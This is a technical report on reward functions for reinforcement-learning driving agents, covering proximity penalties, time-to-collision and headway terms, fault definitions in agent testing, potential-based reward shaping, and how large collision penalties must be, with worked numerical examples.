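# Reward functions that penalise unsafe proximity, and the limits of reward as a safety signal

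## Rewards, episodes and two kinds of fault

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training changes the program so that the total reward goes up. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and self-driving cars. For a car, designers have to decide how much to reward speed, how much to penalise a collision, and whether to penalise near misses at all. A proximity penalty is a term that lowers the reward as the car gets closer to a lane border, a vehicle or another object. Designers add it to teach the car to keep its distance. Testers use it to look for dangerous drives, since a drive with a low total reward may have nearly ended in an accident.

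### One car on a highway

The agent is the software driving the car. At each time step, for example once a second, it receives a description of its surroundings, called the state. In highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, the state can be a short table of vehicle positions and speeds. This table has five rows by default in the version included in EnvPool, a library for running many simulations at once. The agent then chooses an action. The simulator's documentation, hosted by the Farama Foundation, lists five: move one lane left, move one lane right, go faster, go slower, or carry on as before. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts. Textbooks call this set-up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next.

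An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state. With the default settings in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, an episode is a 40-second drive with one decision per second, and a collision ends it early. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many algorithms discount the return, multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a collision penalty nine seconds away counts for 39 per cent of its full value. The calculations below don't include discounting.

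The driving example used from here on comes, with changes, from Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their car cruises on a highway until ten seconds have passed or it hits something, and each time step brings a positive reward above 60 miles per hour and a negative one below. That reward has no term for distance. The version here keeps the ten seconds, divides them into ten one-second steps, and pays for speed by degrees:

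reward per step = speed / 30 − w × closeness − C (only if a collision occurs in that step)

closeness = max(0, 1 − distance / safe distance)

Speed is in metres per second, so a car travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 miles per hour) earns 1 per second. Closeness is 0 at or beyond the safe distance and rises linearly to 1 at contact. The designer picks the weights w and C. For the arithmetic, let the safe distance be 40 metres, w = 1 and C = 10.

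Now a truck is 70 metres ahead of the car, travelling at 20 m/s. The car approaches at 30 m/s, closing the gap by 10 metres every second, and brakes only when the gap is down to 20 metres. It then follows at the truck's speed. The episode below ignores braking time and gives the gap at the end of each second.

| Second | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Closeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
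| 2 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.17 each |

The return is 5.08. If the car had slowed two seconds earlier and followed at 40 metres, it would have received 1 in each of the first three seconds and 0.67 in each of the other seven, for a return of 7.67. If w is zero, tailgating has the higher return, at 8.33, while keeping back still gets 7.67. The two drives tie when w is about 0.2, so on this stretch of road any larger weight gives the longer gap the higher return.

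Some designers don't want such a term. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* describes the usual highway-env reward as a speed term minus a collision term. It explains that the simulator deliberately leaves out following distance because a car penalised for crashing will learn to keep its distance anyway, in case the vehicle in front brakes. The same page forbids negative rewards, because an agent that can only lose reward may do best by crashing early to end the episode. This could happen in the running example. With w = 2, the agent loses a third of a point for every second it follows the truck at 20 metres, so if C is small enough, it loses less by crashing early.

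### Functional faults and reward faults

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish functional faults from reward faults. A functional fault is an episode that enters a state violating a stated requirement, such as "the car must not hit obstacles", whatever its return. A reward fault is an episode whose return falls below a set threshold, whether or not anything unsafe happened. In their examples, a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign has a functional fault, and one that arrives an hour late has a reward fault.

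The two definitions are independent, so all four combinations can occur. The table below shows each one in the running example, where the reward-fault threshold is 6 and the car is required to avoid collisions and stop at stop signs. In the last row, the car has moved to a country road with a stop sign.

| Drive | Return | Functional fault | Reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows early and follows the truck at 40 m | 7.67 | no | no |
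| Crawls along an empty road at 12 m/s | 4.00 | no | yes |
| Holds 30 m/s and hits the truck in second 7 | −5.50 | yes | yes |
| Passes a stop sign at 25 m/s with nobody near | 8.33 | yes | no |

The stop-sign drive earns the most of the four because nothing is close to the car, there is no collision, and the formula has no term for signs. Suppose another car on that road obeys the law, braking to a halt and pulling away again, with speeds over the ten seconds of 25, 25, 15, 5, 0, 5, 15, 25, 25 and 25 m/s. It earns 5.5, ends up 85 metres behind the car that ran the sign, and falls below the threshold, so a test based on return alone would label the lawful drive faulty. This is partly because the threshold is too high for a road with a stop in it, but any threshold low enough to pass the lawful drive would also pass the unlawful one.

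Adding a penalty for the unsafe act helps only if the penalty is big enough. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that an episode with a functional fault can still earn an acceptable reward when unsafe actions are penalised. If a car drives cleanly at 30 m/s for nine seconds and in the tenth hits a vehicle that has cut in, its return with C = 10 is −1. In highway-env's default settings, a collision subtracts 1 and a second at full speed earns 0.4, so a crash cancels the reward from 2.5 seconds at full speed. With the same ratio here, C would be 2.5 and the same drive would earn 6.5, enough to pass the threshold.

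The tailgating drive above, which scored 5.08, is a reward fault. It is also a functional fault only if someone has stated a minimum following distance, such as 25 metres. The same distinction appears in Cart-Pole, a toy problem that Zolfagharian and colleagues use as a test case, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. They count the cart running off its track as a functional fault, since that could cause damage, but treat the pole tipping over as ordinary behaviour. Episodes that end after 150 steps have the same return whichever of the two ended them.

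Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) call the same things unsafe states and unsafe episodes in *SMARLA*, a later paper on monitoring agents while they run. Their example is a car that learns to speed because speeding gets it to its goal, and its reward, sooner.

A functional fault describes what happened in the episode, and the policy may not be to blame. If the test begins with the car doing 30 m/s between barriers and a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead, even hard braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop the car. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a state "bad" when every policy leads from it to an unsafe state, and argues that starting an agent there reveals nothing about what it has learned. Testers usually cannot prove that a state is bad. As a practical substitute, Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning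 Agents*, accept a failed test as valid only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task. This filter is cautious and discards some real failures, because both policies can fail a task that was possible to complete.

Testing papers also often use the word "crash" for both kinds of fault. In their experiments with CARLA, a detailed urban driving simulator, Kang and colleagues count a test as a crash if the car collides or fails to reach its destination within 200 steps. In their Mountain Car task, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a crash means only that the car did not reach the top in time. A crash count may therefore include collisions, failures to arrive in time, or both.

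### Three uses of the same number

The return serves as a training target, helps testers decide what to try next, and is used to judge whether a drive was safe. Each use requires the return to have a different property, so a return that works for one may not work for the others.

When a reward is used for training, the policy with the highest average return has to be one that people actually want on the road. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a bold policy earns 9 on ninety-nine drives out of a hundred and −5.5, a collision, on the remaining one. Its average is 8.86, well above the 7.67 of the car that always keeps back, so a learning algorithm choosing between them should pick the bold one, even though at ten seconds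 a drive it crashes about every 17 minutes.

Even specialists find it hard to write a reward that encodes the task they intend. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. One cause was that they scored each situation separately, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward. A driving reward can therefore look reasonable at every moment and still favour the wrong behaviour over a whole drive.

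A tester needs less from the reward, because the policy is now fixed and low return only has to occur more often near danger than elsewhere. False alarms are tolerable because someone will check the episode afterwards; the car driving slowly at 12 m/s wastes only a little of the tester's time. STARLA, the test method for which Zolfagharian and colleagues defined their two kinds of fault, uses return in this way, as one of several guides. However, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, accept that low rewards often accompany failures but point out that a well-trained agent earns high rewards nearly everywhere. In Cart-Pole, every test that the agent passes yields exactly the same return, so return cannot be used to rank those tests.

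Two simplified rewards show that a reward can suit training but not guiding a tester, or the reverse. The first penalises only closeness and gives nothing for speed. A car parked away from traffic would get the highest possible reward, so training need not produce anything better. Yet sorting an existing car's drives from lowest reward to highest would put its closest encounters first. The second reward, used in highway-env, is speed minus a collision penalty. It may well train a car that keeps its distance, as its designers hope. But it ranks drives without a collision by speed alone, so a tester looking for near misses with the same sort would find the slow drives first.

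Using reward to pass or fail an episode is its most demanding use, because the reward has to agree with the requirements on every episode. Software engineers call the check that passes or fails a test the test oracle. Lin and colleagues define theirs as a condition on the state, with no mention of reward. By contrast, AgentFuzz, a method described by Kang and colleagues, labels an episode as failed when its total reward is below a preset threshold. In this report's terms, AgentFuzz detects reward faults. Applied to the table of four drives, its rule would fail the crawling car and pass the one that ignored the stop sign.

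Booth and colleagues observe that researchers outside testing also often use the reward function itself to measure success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) instead distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which the designer judges the result, as Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed in 2009. Even a separate measure can miss danger. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch, and its policy reached at least 75 per cent on the reward supplied with the simulator, which served as the benchmark score. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same policy scored poorly on a different measure built to reflect human preferences.

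## How closeness is measured and turned into a penalty

The highway formula in the previous section measures closeness by distance and converts it linearly into a penalty. Designers also use other measures, such as the time left before a collision, and nonlinear penalties. Every combination fails to penalise some dangerous situations, and most penalise some harmless ones.

### Penalties based on distance

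The simplest design is a fixed penalty below a threshold distance. Suppose the car loses 0.5 for every second that the gap is under 40 metres. The penalty is the same at 39 metres as at 1 metre, so a car that is already too close gains nothing by dropping back a little. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found several rewards that apply this kind of conditional penalty to near-collisions as well as collisions.

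A linear ramp, like the one in the highway example, lowers the penalty whenever the car drops back, even slightly. But each metre closer adds the same amount, so moving from 39 metres to 38 adds as much penalty as closing the last metre to the car ahead.

An exponential curve concentrates the penalty around the obstacle. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, used one to train a car on a simulated three-lane motorway:

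penalty = e^−(distance − safe distance)

With distances in metres, the penalty is 1 at exactly the safe distance, 0.37 one metre further back and 0.007 five metres further back. Two metres inside the safe distance, it is 7.4. Makantasis and colleagues also treat any value of 1 or more as a collision, which adds a further penalty of 20. This creates nearly a hard boundary around the vehicle ahead, with very little penalty before the car reaches it. The penalty applies only to vehicles in the car's own lane, so a lorry passing half a metre away in the next lane adds no penalty.

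A penalty based on distance alone does not account for closing speed, whatever the shape of its curve. At 20 metres behind the truck, the car receives the same penalty whether it is closing on the truck at 10 m/s, matching the truck's speed or falling behind.

### Time to collision and time headway

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the usual penalty as zero above a critical threshold and, below it, either a constant or the inverse of the time to collision, which makes the penalty at one second twice the penalty at two. They consider time to collision a better guide to risk than distance or headway, because a low value means an immediate response is needed, while two cars can be close together without the situation being critical.

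Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, give a version with all its numbers. They trained a roadside computer to control several automated cars at an intersection, and for each pair of vehicles within a set radius the reward falls by

penalty = 2 × e^(−time to collision / 3)

with time in seconds. Two seconds costs 1.03 and six seconds costs 0.27.

When two cars travel at equal speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. Yu and colleagues replace the zero with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but the time to collision is still huge, so two cars a metre apart, both travelling at 20 m/s, receive almost no penalty. If the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the other didn't react, they would touch in half a second.

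The formula also uses the absolute difference between the two speeds, so cars separating at 10 m/s incur the same penalty as cars approaching at 10 m/s across the same gap. If "speed" here means speed without direction, two cars approaching the same intersection from different roads at equal speed would seem to be in no danger.

Time headway is the gap divided by the following car's own speed, or roughly how long the car would take to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead. At 20 m/s with a one-metre gap, the headway is 0.05 seconds, so a headway penalty captures tailgating at equal speed, though it misses other things. The table below compares three penalties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance penalty is the 40-metre ramp, the time-to-collision penalty is the curve from Yu and colleagues without its weight of 2, and the headway penalty is a ramp that falls from 1 at zero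 seconds to 0 at two seconds.

| Situation | Distance penalty | Time-to-collision penalty | Headway penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, truck ahead doing 20 m/s, gap 20 m | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 20 m/s, truck ahead doing 20 m/s, gap 20 m | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 m/s, truck ahead doing 20 m/s, gap 1 m | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 30 m/s, stationary lorry ahead, gap 60 m | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 1 m/s, stopped car ahead, gap 2 m | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0 |

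The distance and headway penalties fail most seriously with the stationary lorry. The car needs 56 metres to stop, which leaves it 4 metres, or about an eighth of a second, to react, yet both penalties are still zero. The time-to-collision penalty is too high in the last row, where a car creeping forward in a traffic jam can stop within about 6 centimetres but receives the same penalty as the car heading towards the lorry at motorway speed.

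Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous term "such as TTC [time to collision] or headway". Going by the table, a designer would do better to use both TTC and headway.

### Lane centres and road borders

A lane-centre penalty grows with the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane. If the penalty is that distance divided by half the lane width, it is 0.29 for a car half a metre off centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide. A border penalty depends on the space between the side of the car and the lane line. In the same lane, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres on each side when centred. If the penalty rises linearly from 0 when 0.5 metres of space remain to 1 at the line, the car can move up to 0.3 metres off centre without penalty, and the penalty reaches 0.4 at half a metre off centre.

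Both penalties depend on where the line is, not on what lies beyond it. A car loses as much reward for drifting half a metre towards an empty hard shoulder as for drifting half a metre towards a cliff edge. The penalties can even discourage careful driving, because a car loses reward for moving over to give a cyclist more room but not for brushing past the cyclist from the exact centre of its lane. Some designers add a separate penalty for leaving the road, but it too is the same for a grass verge and a ravine unless they grade it by what is there.

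### Which terms designers use

Penalties for closeness to other road users are rare. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined around 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. Its table of reward terms cites 72 papers with a collision penalty, 38 with a penalty for straying from the lane centre or planned path, and only three that reward distance from nearby obstacles. The review mentions a handful of others that use time to collision, time headway, distance to the vehicle in front, or a penalty when a pedestrian enters a buffer zone. That makes about ten papers that measure closeness to other road users, about a quarter of the number that penalise straying from the lane centre or path.

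Abouelazm and colleagues look beyond CARLA and describe a similar pattern. They cite twelve works for a plain collision penalty, four for penalties that include near-collisions, three for distance and three for time to collision. Headway appears once among the measures of risk.

They also criticise most of the rewards they reviewed for adding the terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress or comfort. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, so a safe distance chosen for a dry motorway would still apply on ice. They knew of no reward that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for keeping a safe gap even in the worst case. Makantasis and colleagues borrowed ideas from those rules, but kept them outside the reward as separate checks on the car's behaviour.

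### Braking between two vehicles

Some recent designs combine several measures. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied an emergency stop by three vehicles in a row, with the agent controlling the middle one. If it brakes as hard as it can, the vehicle behind may hit it, so the reward takes account of the gaps on both sides. For each gap, the penalty before weighting is

penalty = S(−time to collision / τ) + S(k × (target distance − distance))

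S is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The designer chooses τ and k, which set how sharply the two halves respond. The time to collision here is the time until the gap shrinks to a safety buffer, which may be zero.

The distance half is 0.5 at the target distance and rises as the gap shrinks. The other half falls to zero as the closing speed does, so when two vehicles travel a metre apart at the same speed, only the distance half reflects how close they are.

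As printed, however, the formula gives the wrong result when a gap is opening. The closing speed is then negative, which makes the time to collision negative too, and the first half of the penalty rises above 0.5. That half would penalise a vehicle pulling away more than one about to collide. The code may handle negative values separately.

The collision penalty is also graded, increasing with the square of the relative speed, so an impact at 10 m/s is penalised four times as heavily as one at 5 m/s. This addresses a weakness that Abouelazm and colleagues point out in fixed penalties, which are the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

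### Parking with ten centimetres to spare

A safe distance of several metres is too large to use in a car park. In *REAP* (May 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained a car about 1.9 metres wide to park in spaces that included a mechanical slot with side panels. The slot is only 2.1 metres wide, which leaves about 10 centimetres on each side of a successfully parked car. Their reward has two terms for closeness.

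The predictive collision term applies to the path the car is about to drive over the next half second. The simulator calculates what share of the path's length would be in collision with an obstacle, and the penalty depends on that share. A path that is 80 per cent in collision therefore receives a larger penalty than one that is 20 per cent in collision, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both.

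The soft collision term deals with paths that pass close to an obstacle without touching it. It starts from a clearance score:

score = (clearance / d₀)^τ, or 1 if the clearance is more than d₀

reward term = lowest score along the path − score at the start of the path

Clearance is the distance from the edge of the car to the nearest obstacle. Li and colleagues set d₀ to 1 metre and τ to 0.5, which makes the score the square root of the clearance in metres. If the car moves from 64 centimetres away to 25, its score drops by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. Because of the square root, the score falls fastest over the last few centimetres. Moving from 10 centimetres to 5 lowers it by 0.09, but moving from 95 to 90 lowers it by only 0.03. With τ = 1 the score would be linear, and both moves would lower it by 0.05.

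Because the path includes its starting point, the lowest score can never be higher than the starting one. Moving away from a pillar therefore brings no reward, and standing still 5 centimetres from it adds no further penalty. This rule penalises the car for getting closer, whereas the highway example penalises it for every second that it stays close. This suits parking, since the car has to finish in a tight space and may need many small movements to get there. On a motorway, the same rule would penalise a tailgater once for closing the gap, then let it keep following at that distance without further penalty.

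### Multiplying the reward for progress

In the designs described so far, closeness is subtracted from the reward. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, mostly multiply instead. Their planner, which they later tried out on a full-size truck, learns from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. It plans 3.2 seconds at a time in 32 steps, and its reward, published in October 2026, is calculated at each step:

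reward = progress × area × centre × direction × speed × time to collision × comfort − area penalty − time-to-collision penalty

Progress is the distance covered along the route, scaled by speed and capped at what the speed limit allows. Driving backwards counts as zero progress. The six factors cover staying on the drivable area, keeping to the lane centre, heading the right way, speed, time to collision and comfort. Each factor is limited to between 0.1 and 1, except comfort, which has a minimum of 0.5.

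The time-to-collision factor changes only between 0.5 and 3 seconds. If it rises linearly from 0.1 to 1, a time to collision of two seconds gives a factor of 0.64, so a vehicle that makes full progress and is otherwise perfect would earn 0.64 instead of 1. Below 0.95 seconds, the separate time-to-collision penalty is also subtracted. The area penalty has a soft threshold of 0.3 metres. If the vehicle collides with something or strays more than 0.5 metres off the drivable area at any point in a 3.2-second stretch, the whole stretch gets a return of −5, and the agent receives no credit for anything that would have followed.

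The −5 for a crash is small compared with the rest of the reward. If full progress is worth 1 per step, a perfect stretch earns about 27.5 after discounting, so a crash lowers the agent's return mainly through the reward it misses.

With multiplication, poor driving reduces the reward without making it negative. This largely removes the incentive to crash early that the highway-env documentation warns about. Only the two subtracted penalties can make the reward for a step negative.

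The effect of each factor also depends on the others. When the time-to-collision factor is 0.1 and everything else is perfect, a drop in the lane-centre factor from 1 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.05, compared with 0.5 on an empty road. When progress is zero, the factors have no effect. If a truck has stopped across a junction and another vehicle is heading straight for it, the truck's reward stays at zero until the time to collision falls to 0.95 seconds, when the subtracted penalty starts. There is no factor for distance or headway, so a truck following a metre behind another at the same speed can still earn the full reward.

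### Choosing the numbers

A designer who uses distance must choose a safe threshold, which depends on speed. The 40 metres in the highway example is a two-second headway at 20 m/s but only 1.3 seconds at 30 m/s. If the threshold is too long, the penalty will apply almost constantly in dense traffic, and if it is too short, the penalty may not begin until the car can no longer stop in time.

The slope of the penalty curve determines how much a small change in behaviour changes the reward. Where the curve is flat, a slightly wider gap does not raise the reward, so training does not favour it and a tester cannot use the reward to rank one drive above another. The exponential curve from Makantasis and colleagues is almost flat beyond five metres from the safe distance, so a car that stays 6 metres clear of that distance gets nearly the same reward as one that stays 60 metres clear.

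Designers mostly choose the weights by trial and error. Makantasis and colleagues settled on 1 for closeness, 20 for a collision and 0.5 for the square of the difference between actual and desired speed, with much smaller weights for acceleration and lane changes. With speeds in metres per second, the penalty for driving 2 m/s too slowly is 2 per step, while the penalty for being one metre outside the safe distance is only 0.37. The reward therefore favours keeping speed up until the car is very close. Makantasis and colleagues warn that too small a weight on speed could leave the car crawling or stationary.

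Yu and colleagues, who also tuned their weights over repeated training runs, set the penalty for a collision at 50. Two vehicles at a time to collision of two seconds would take about 49 steps to accumulate the same penalty. Such comparisons depend on the length of a step. If a designer moves from one decision per second to ten without changing the weights, the same drive incurs ten times the closeness penalty, but a collision is still penalised only once.

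The designer must also decide where the measurements come from. Li and colleagues calculate their soft collision term from the simulator's own map of obstacles. During training, the critic network, which estimates future reward, also receives exact maps, while the actor network, which drives, receives only camera images and the chosen parking space. Delavari and colleagues describe a CARLA study with a similar split, in which the reward depends on collision and lane-deviation signals that the agent does not observe. This keeps the penalty accurate even when the cameras are inaccurate. But the agent can lose reward for approaching a pedestrian it could not see, and a car on a real road has no exact map from which to calculate the same reward.

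Other rewards depend on what sensors detect. Makantasis and colleagues add up penalties only for vehicles that the car can sense, up to 100 metres ahead and 60 metres behind. Selim and colleagues use the objects tracked in the recorded scenes. In either case, an object missing from the data adds no penalty, however close the vehicle comes to it. If the policy depends on the same data, a cyclist whom the sensors missed affects neither the driving decision nor the penalty, so a drive that nearly hit the cyclist can end with a perfect return.

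## What theory says a proximity penalty does to behaviour

A proximity penalty changes behaviour when it gives close driving a lower return than cautious driving. The penalty weight needed depends on how much reward the car gains by driving close. If the weight is too large, the car may get the highest return by not driving at all.

### The range of usable weights

In the highway example, the reward per second is speed / 30 − w × closeness, with C subtracted for a collision. Suppose the car comes up behind slower traffic. It can follow at 25 m/s from beyond the safe distance, for a return of 8.33 over ten seconds, or squeeze past at 30 m/s, with a closeness of 0.5 for four seconds and a 2 per cent risk of a collision. With C = 10, that risk lowers the expected return by 0.2, so squeezing past has an expected return of 9.8 − 2w over the same ten seconds, if we ignore the speed reward lost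 after a crash. Following has the higher return once w exceeds about 0.73.

The designer could instead leave w at zero and raise the collision penalty, C. The close pass then returns 10 − 0.02 × C, so C must exceed about 83 before following returns more. If the collision risk were 1 in 1,000, C would have to exceed 1,667. With C = 10 and no proximity penalty, the close pass returns more than following at any collision risk below 17 per cent. Anyone can calculate this tolerated risk for a published reward in the same way.

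Dense traffic sets the upper limit on w, because the car cannot avoid being close to something. If it follows another vehicle at 25 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, closeness is 0.5 in every second and the return is 8.33 − 5w. A car parked away from the traffic gets 0, so parking gives the higher return once w exceeds about 1.67.

| Behaviour over ten seconds | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
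| Close pass at 30 m/s | 9.80 | 8.80 | 7.80 | 5.80 |
| Following at 25 m/s, beyond the safe distance | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Following at 25 m/s, 20 m gap | 8.33 | 5.83 | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| Following at 10 m/s, 20 m gap | 3.33 | 0.83 | −1.67 | −6.67 |
| Parked away from traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In traffic at 25 m/s, any weight between 0.73 and 1.67 discourages the close pass and still keeps the car moving. In traffic at 10 m/s, however, parking already earns more reward than driving at w = 0.67, so no single weight discourages the close pass and keeps the car moving at both speeds. The fixed safe distance causes this problem because it penalises a 20-metre gap even at 10 m/s, where that gap is a comfortable two-second headway.

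### Why a penalty at every step teaches sooner

A collision penalty of 100 with no proximity penalty also favours following, which returns 8.33 on average against 8 for passing. But 98 out of 100 close passes end without a collision and return 10, so almost every attempt makes passing look better than it is. Because the return from a pass has a standard deviation of 14, the agent would need about 7,000 passes before the difference of a third of a point reached two standard errors. With w = 1, a pass that ends safely returns 8, which is less than following returns, so even the first pass is evidence that following is better.

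The proximity penalty also arrives sooner than a collision penalty after the decision that caused it. In the close pass, it starts in the first close second, while a collision might not come until the fourth. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of extra rewards through the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of states instead of the size of the whole problem, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026).

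Neural networks can also forget rare collisions. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that has learned to avoid crashes stops producing examples of them. As crashes disappear from its training data, the network's estimates drift and the agent crashes again. A large collision penalty does not prevent this, because the agent no longer receives it.

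Lipton and colleagues' remedy resembles a learned proximity penalty. A second network estimates the probability that the current state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and training subtracts that probability, multiplied by a weight, from the agent's estimate of future reward. The second network's examples of dangerous states are kept permanently and make up half of every training batch. They found that the method seemed not to help when the number of steps was too small, because the penalty then began only once a catastrophe was inevitable. The 40-metre distance penalty also begins too late to prevent a collision when the car approaches a stationary lorry at 30 m/s.

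An agent penalised for collisions but not for proximity may fail to learn the task. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm reaching for a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without a proximity term ended up colliding every time. The reward also included a small penalty for every step, which may have favoured crashing early.

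### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good outcomes, to speed up learning. It can go wrong, as it did in 1998 when Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and the agent rode in a loop to keep collecting that reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for promising states and low for bad ones. At every step, the agent receives an additional reward:

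F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. For an episode of T steps, only the two ends are left:

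total = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in the final state, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the episode started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

To put a proximity term in this form, let the potential be minus the closeness, which corresponds to w = 1. With γ = 0.9, the close pass brings these additional rewards:

| Step | Closeness before | Closeness after | Added reward | After discounting |
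|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.450 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.041 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.036 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.328 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

The agent loses reward as it moves close and regains all of it by the time it has moved away, so the close pass still earns more total reward than following, however large w is. A plain proximity penalty doesn't return the lost reward, so it can make following the better choice.

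The parking reward from Li and colleagues also does not cancel the penalty when the car backs away from a pillar, so it can change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not mean every other form will change it. In the highway example, the close pass still scores highest under a plain penalty with w = 0.5, but not with w = 1.

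The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every final state, including when a time limit cuts the episode short, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If a car crashes from a closeness of 0.75, the shaping term returns 0.75 on impact, and only the collision penalty discourages the crash. If the designer leaves out that return, the shaping term acts as an extra collision penalty. Similarly, a car still tailgating when the ten seconds run out needs the return, or it will end with a loss that a car further back avoids.

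Müller and Kudenko also point out that when potentials are negative, as they are here, the agent can receive a small positive reward for making its position slightly worse. With γ = 0.9, closing the gap from 20 metres to 18 earns 0.005. This doesn't change the best policy, but early in training it rewards the agent for moving closer.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given this kind of shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. The shaping in effect gives the agent an initial estimate that close states are bad, which experience can override. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof covers learners that keep a table of values, and that the equivalence may not hold for neural networks.

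Potential-based shaping therefore suits a designer whose other rewards already favour keeping a distance. With C = 100, following is the best policy, and shaping could help the agent learn it without any risk that it parks instead. With C = 10, passing closely is the best policy, so a designer who wants a different one has to change the reward in a way the theorem does not cover.

### How large a penalty for unsafe states must be

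Raising the collision penalty is one such change. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large it must be for the best policy to avoid unsafe states. The designer specifies which states count as violations, such as collisions. Other states are "irrecoverable", equivalent to the "bad" states, because no policy can avoid a violation from them. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. From the violation onwards, the agent receives a fixed penalty P at every step for ever.

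Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, for a discounted return of

[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − P × γᴴ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at worst r_min at every step, or r_min / (1 − γ) in total. The safe action is certain to be better if even this exceeds the best unsafe return. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

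P > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

A car travelling at 30 m/s can stop in just under four seconds, so in the highway example H is 4 for a stationary obstacle. With no proximity penalty, the reward per second lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, P must exceed 1 / 0.656 − 1, or about 0.52. The agent receives this penalty at every step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 0.52 / (1 − 0.9), or 5.2, at the moment of the crash.

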